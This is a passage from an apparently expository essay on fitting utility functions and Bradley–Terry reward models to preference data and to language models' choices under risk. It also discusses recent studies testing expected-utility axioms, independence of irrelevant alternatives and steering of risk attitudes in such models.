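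These scores don't show that a model has a CARA utility function. One test question offers a choice between a 14 per cent chance of losing 70,000 dollars with a gain of 28,000 otherwise, and a 22 per cent chance of the same loss with a gain of 890,000 otherwise. A CARA agent with α at 0.01 takes the first option, but so does an agent that only minimises the chance of a loss. The two are almost indistinguishable at these stakes, because the CARA agent would give up the extra 862,000 dollars even to reduce the chance of the loss by less than one in 10^400. The CARA agent obeys continuity, but in practice it behaves like an agent with lexicographic rewards. Questions close to the point of indifference are more informative, and on those, one of Dhoot and colleagues' models was too cautious every time.

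## What happens when one utility function is fitted to context-dependent choices?

Developers of language models usually ask people which of two responses is better and fit a numerical reward to the answers, rather than writing down a reward that expresses their goal. Researchers also fit utility functions to language models' choices to find out what the models prefer. Both procedures assign a number to every outcome, even when no single utility function describes the choices.

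### Rewards fitted to comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Developers commonly train it with the Bradley–Terry model, on which the probability that someone prefers response A to response B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(A) − r(B)])).

Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring A, ln[P/(1 − P)], equal the difference in reward, r(A) − r(B). If people prefer A nine times out of ten, the odds are 9 to 1 and the difference is ln 9, or about 2.20. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses with a high expected reward.

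This procedure treats the rewards as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities but measures them without using lotteries. The difference between two rewards depends on how often people agree about which answer is better. Suppose people prefer a correct answer to the same answer with a typo 95 per cent of the time, and to a dangerously wrong answer 99 per cent of the time. The typo then lowers the reward by 2.94 and the dangerous error lowers it by 4.60. A language model that maximises expected reward would accept up to a 64 per cent risk of the dangerous error to avoid a certain typo, although nobody compared those gambles. People agree about the typo because it is easy to see, even though it hardly matters.

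### Context that the data leave out

Suppose readers in a hurry prefer a short response A to a long response B 90 per cent of the time, while students prefer A 20 per cent of the time. Each group supplies half the comparisons, and the data don't record which group a comparison came from.

| Data | Share preferring A | r(A) − r(B) |
|---|---|---|
| Readers in a hurry | 90% | 2.20 |
| Students | 20% | −1.39 |
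| Both together | 55% | 0.20 |

The pooled difference matches neither group's difference nor their average, which is 0.41. A language model that maximises the pooled reward always gives A, which 55 per cent of people prefer. If it could tell the groups apart and gave B to the students, 85 per cent of people would get the response they prefer.

The pooled reward follows the majority when there are only two responses, but it may not when there are three. Suppose 60 per cent of comparisons come from a context in which people always rank A above B above C, and 40 per cent from one in which they always rank B above C above A. If each pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting rewards are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. B gets the highest reward even though people prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time. In the best fit, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so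 the rewards rank responses by total wins, and B has the most because it always beats C. Without C in the data, A would have a higher reward than B.

The obvious remedy is to record the context and let the reward depend on it. This redescribes the outcome as, for example, "a short answer for someone in a hurry". The familiar problem is that if every comparison had its own context, some reward would fit any data. Rewards in different contexts also have no common zero. People compare two responses for the same reader, so adding 10 to every reward in the hurried context changes none of the predictions. This is harmless if the language model can't affect the context. But a model trained on whole conversations might be able to make its readers hurry, and the comparisons don't determine whether to reward or penalise it for doing so.

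Another approach trains a network to predict directly which of two responses people will prefer, without placing responses on a single scale. Such a network can represent cycles. In the earlier example of three options that each beat the next with probability 5/9, a Bradley–Terry model would give all three the same reward and predict an even split for every pair. The direct predictor can get all three probabilities right, but it doesn't supply a quantity to maximise. One can still look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, such as choosing each option a third of the time in this example.

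Pooling can also affect which theory of choice appears to fit best. In one comparison in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), a rival model scored 408 points better than utility models fitted to the pooled choices, on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters, but no better than utility models fitted separately to each simulated participant. The paper acknowledges that differences between participants' preferences for money could explain the result.

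### Utilities fitted to a language model's choices

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, fits utility functions to the preferences that language models express. It also tests whether the value fitted to a lottery matches the expectation of the utilities fitted to its outcomes, which it calls the expected utility property. The paper concludes that language models have coherent value systems that emerge in training. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Andrews summarises the paper as finding that larger models largely satisfy the expected utility axioms but sometimes have unappealing goals.

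The test is informative because the lottery's value comes from comparisons that include the lottery itself, so it could differ from the expected utility of its outcomes. If the two match, a scale based on how consistently the model chooses agrees with one based on how it treats risk.

A mismatch is harder to interpret, because an agent can fail the test without violating an axiom. Suppose an agent obeys all four axioms and has utilities of 0, 0.8 and 1 for sums of 0, 100 and 500, but the log-odds of its choices follow differences in 10u² instead of u. The fitted values of the three sums are then 0, 6.4 and 10. A 0.8 chance of 500 also gets a fitted value of 6.4, since the agent is indifferent between it and 100 for sure, but the expectation of the fitted values is 8. The two differ because the fit assumed the wrong relation between utility and randomness.

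### Testing the axioms directly

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested several families of language models on completeness, transitivity, continuity and substitution. For completeness, they asked each question twice, reversing the order of the options the second time, and counted a change of answer as a violation. For substitution, they checked whether mixing both options with the same third lottery reversed the model's preference. Models that generate a chain of reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answer at once.

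Their example of a substitution question is a weak test of the axiom. The prompt tells the model to maximise its monetary gain and choose between a 67 per cent chance of 30 dollars and a 67 per cent chance of 20 dollars, with 10 dollars otherwise in both cases. The first option is better on almost any theory. Buchak's agent would choose it, and so would anyone who makes Allais's choices. Choosing it therefore doesn't distinguish expected utility from its rivals, and a model that chooses the second option is confused or failing to follow instructions.

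The continuity test has a similar limitation. It offers a choice between 20 dollars for sure and a gamble that pays either 30 or 10 dollars, and raises the chance of 30 dollars in steps of 5 percentage points. A model passes if it switches once. But an agent that refuses any risk of ending up with 10 dollars violates continuity and still passes, because it switches once, between 95 and 100 per cent. Andrews points out that continuity conditions have no content for a finite collection of options.

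Andrews prefers theorems designed for finite data. One of them, by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, gives the exact conditions under which a set of portfolio choices fits expected utility with some probabilities and some concave utility function. If a model's choices meet these conditions, no further test of the same choices can show that they don't fit. Many different utility functions may still fit those choices, and all of them may be terrible. He also proposes penalising violations during training, which requires no human labels.

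How the choices are grouped matters. Andrews cites a 2025 finding that giving language models specialist roles, such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert", makes their choices from budgets substantially less consistent. He recommends fixing a role for each batch of questions and testing consistency within it, since a forecaster and a shopper need not have the same beliefs and preferences. Menus need the same care, because a penalty that treated each slice of cake as one outcome, whatever else was on the plate, would discourage the polite choice that Sen's guest makes.

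### Adding an irrelevant option

Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested independence of irrelevant alternatives in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. Their version says that adding an option clearly worse than both A and B should leave the odds of choosing A over B unchanged. Substitution concerns adding the same chance of a third lottery to both options. The agent with the squared risk function gives each lottery a value that doesn't depend on the menu, so she can satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives while violating substitution.

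The Bradley–Terry model, extended to three or more options, satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the odds of choosing A over B depend only on the difference in their rewards, r(A) − r(B). If adding a third option changes those odds, no single reward for each option can fit the choices made both with and without it.

Buchanan and Foster gave 12 language models choices between portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. For the seven models with public weights, they calculated the odds of each answer from the network's scores for each letter, and used 930 prompts to test independence. For the five private models, they estimated the odds from repeated answers or used probabilities that the provider supplied. The table gives some of the compliance scores, where 1 means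 full compliance.

| Model | Indifference between identical portfolios | Transitivity | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |

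The scores in the last column measure how stable the odds between A and B are when the extra option is added, not the share of questions a model got right. In a single comparison, a score of 0.122 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15, while 0.920 means a factor of about 1.2. Most of these changes don't reverse the ranking, so they affect what the model chooses mainly when A and B are close.

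The first column shows how strongly some models favour a position on the list. When both portfolios are identical, Gemma 4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet almost always pick the same letter. Buchanan and Foster correct for this in the other tests by presenting each menu in more than one order. Averaging over order without checking for this bias can be misleading. Tak and colleagues found that one version of Olmo 3 seemed indifferent between an urn with known odds and one with unknown odds, as an expected utility maximiser with no reason to favour a colour would be. But its choices mostly followed the random order of the options.

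Buchanan and Foster then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. They assumed that a portfolio is worth its mean return minus β times the mean of its squared return, which is the expectation of a quadratic utility function. All 12 models had a positive β, so all were risk-averse, but the estimates ranged from 0.003 to 0.011. For the seven public models, the formula accounted for 89 to 98 per cent of the variation in log-odds.

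Such a good fit is not evidence for the substitution axiom, which they didn't test. A rule that subtracts β times the variance violates the axiom, like the similar objective in the last section. The two rules differ only by β times the square of the mean. With β at 0.004 and returns of at most 18 per cent, the difference is never more than 1.3 percentage points, so a close fit for one rule doesn't exclude the other.

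### Reasoning and wording

When language models have time to reason, they mostly choose the option with the higher expected value, or average payout. According to *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and two other models took a gamble in 94 to 99.9 per cent of cases when it had the higher expected value, and in 0.2 to 10 per cent when it had the lower. When the two options had equal expected values, most models preferred the sure one. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, best fitted the choices of eight out of nine models. But the models showed little loss aversion, the theory's best-known feature. A slightly concave utility function can explain the preference for the sure option at equal expected values.

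Tak and colleagues compared versions of the same model with and without reasoning. With reasoning, the small model Qwen3-4B switched sharply from the sure sum to the gamble where their expected values were equal. Without reasoning, models often gambled at about the same rate whatever the expected values. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) warn in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that a failure like this may result from how the question is phrased or how the model is tested, rather than from a lack of ability. A utility function fitted to answers given without reasoning may therefore poorly predict the same model's choices when it reasons.

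The wording can also change which procedure a model follows. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 language models how much they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. In this game, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize is 2 dollars for heads on the first toss and doubles with each further toss. Each possible length of the game adds 1 dollar to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. People nevertheless offer only small sums, and so did 26 of the models, with a median of 10 dollars. When the researchers limited the game to 20 tosses, 26 models offered its expected value, 21 dollars.

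The full game never pays less than the limited one, so anyone who likes money should be willing to pay at least as much for it. But the medians and counts show that at least 11 models must have offered 10 dollars or less for the full game and about 21 dollars for the limited one. Expected utility can't explain this, even with a cautious utility function, and neither can Buchak's rule. Huang and colleagues suggest that a low bid may come from a learned convention about what a reasonable answer looks like. The bids often fell when the models were asked to answer as a human would, but most of these patterns stayed the same.

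### Changing a model's attitude to risk

Tak and colleagues tried to alter risk attitudes by inducing emotions. When a prompt told Qwen3-4B to answer as a frightened person would, it almost never gambled. A similar prompt to answer as an angry person would made it gamble even when the gamble had the lower expected value. Adding a direction that represents an emotion to the model's internal activity had smaller and more gradual effects. Both methods reduced compliance with the axioms only slightly.

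The researchers say emotion might either disrupt a person's preferences or give her different preferences that are still consistent. In the second case, the emotion is part of the context. The frightened and angry versions of the model would each have their own utility function, and a single function fitted to their pooled choices would describe neither version.

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, started from choices instead of emotions. They had Gemma-2-9B make 3,000 choices between gambles on 0, 50 and 100 dollars. After each choice, they kept the chosen gamble and replaced the other with a random one. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the frequency with which each gamble is kept is proportional to e^r, where r is its value on a single scale, so r can be estimated from these frequencies. They then found which internal activity predicted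 the frequencies and added or subtracted that pattern as the model ran. This made the model take more or fewer risks on four standard gambles with gains and losses, and the effect carried over to tasks such as rating real-world dangers. The method changes behaviour even if the single scale is only approximate. But if a gamble's appeal depends on the gamble it is paired with, the frequencies don't measure a fixed value, and a shift towards risk could come from a change in how the model treats either money or probabilities.

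Buchanan and Foster retrained Llama 3.1 (8B) to have a chosen β. With targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045, they measured 0.000087 and 0.00456 on new menus. They say that both targets lie within the 95 per cent confidence intervals, but going by their standard errors, one target is about four standard errors away and the other three and a half. The results are still close enough for most purposes. Retraining also nearly eliminated the preference for one position. The score for independence of irrelevant alternatives rose from 0.92 to 0.95 with the first target but fell to 0.80 with the second.

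### Three explanations of the same frequencies

Suppose that, over many runs, a language model takes 3,000 dollars for sure instead of a 0.8 chance of 4,000 in 88 per cent of cases. When both chances are a quarter as large, it still takes the safer option, but only in 62 per cent of cases. At least three explanations fit these figures:

- Noise: the model has one utility function and chooses with Bradley–Terry randomness. Scaling down the chances also scales down the difference in expected utility, so the log-odds fall from 2 to 0.5, which gives 62 per cent.
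- A misdescribed outcome: in 26 per cent of runs, the model treats winning nothing after refusing a sure gain as a worse outcome than plain nothing, as Koch and colleagues might suggest. In those runs it takes the sure sum from the first pair and the riskier option from the second. In the other runs it takes the safer option twice (62 per cent) or the riskier option twice (12 per cent).
- A real violation: the division is the same, but in the 26 per cent of runs the model cares only about money and gives extra weight to the worst that could happen.

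If the noise explanation is correct and we pair answers at random, 33 per cent of the pairs show the sure sum followed by the riskier option, and only 7 per cent show the reverse. Echenique and Tserenjigmid call the usual paired test biased against expected utility for this reason. An experimenter can ask the same person both questions several times. But separate sessions with a language model have no memory of each other, so we can't match an answer to one question with a particular answer to the other, and have only the frequencies of the answers.

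*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) adds an explanation from the philosopher Isaac Levi, who read Allais's choices as a failure of completeness. If some options are incomparable, a person can choose A and D without violating the substitution axiom. A forced choice between two letters can't reveal incomparability, because the model has to pick one.

Helzner also studied how much one can learn when the noise explanation is right. He used a rule like Bradley–Terry's, with a parameter for how closely choices follow expected utility. From simulated choices, he could estimate that parameter precisely but could learn little about the agent's probabilities and utilities, which were again hard to separate. Adding lotteries with known probabilities should have helped, but it narrowed the range of plausible utilities by less than 1 per cent. We can therefore be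 confident that an agent nearly maximises some expected utility without knowing its probabilities and utilities.

Better questions can separate some of the explanations. Under the noise explanation, both pairs of Allais's original lotteries should produce the same log-odds, since the differences in expected utility are equal. If the log-odds differ, one can remove the sure gain by replacing A and B with these lotteries:

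| Lottery | Chance of 0 | Chance of 100 | Chance of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A′ | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |
| B′ | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.10 |

An agent that regrets only refusing a guarantee now has no regret, because there is no guarantee to refuse. With utilities of 0, 0.85 and 1, it chooses B′ and D, which is consistent with the substitution axiom. The agent with the squared risk function still chooses A′ and D, which violates it.
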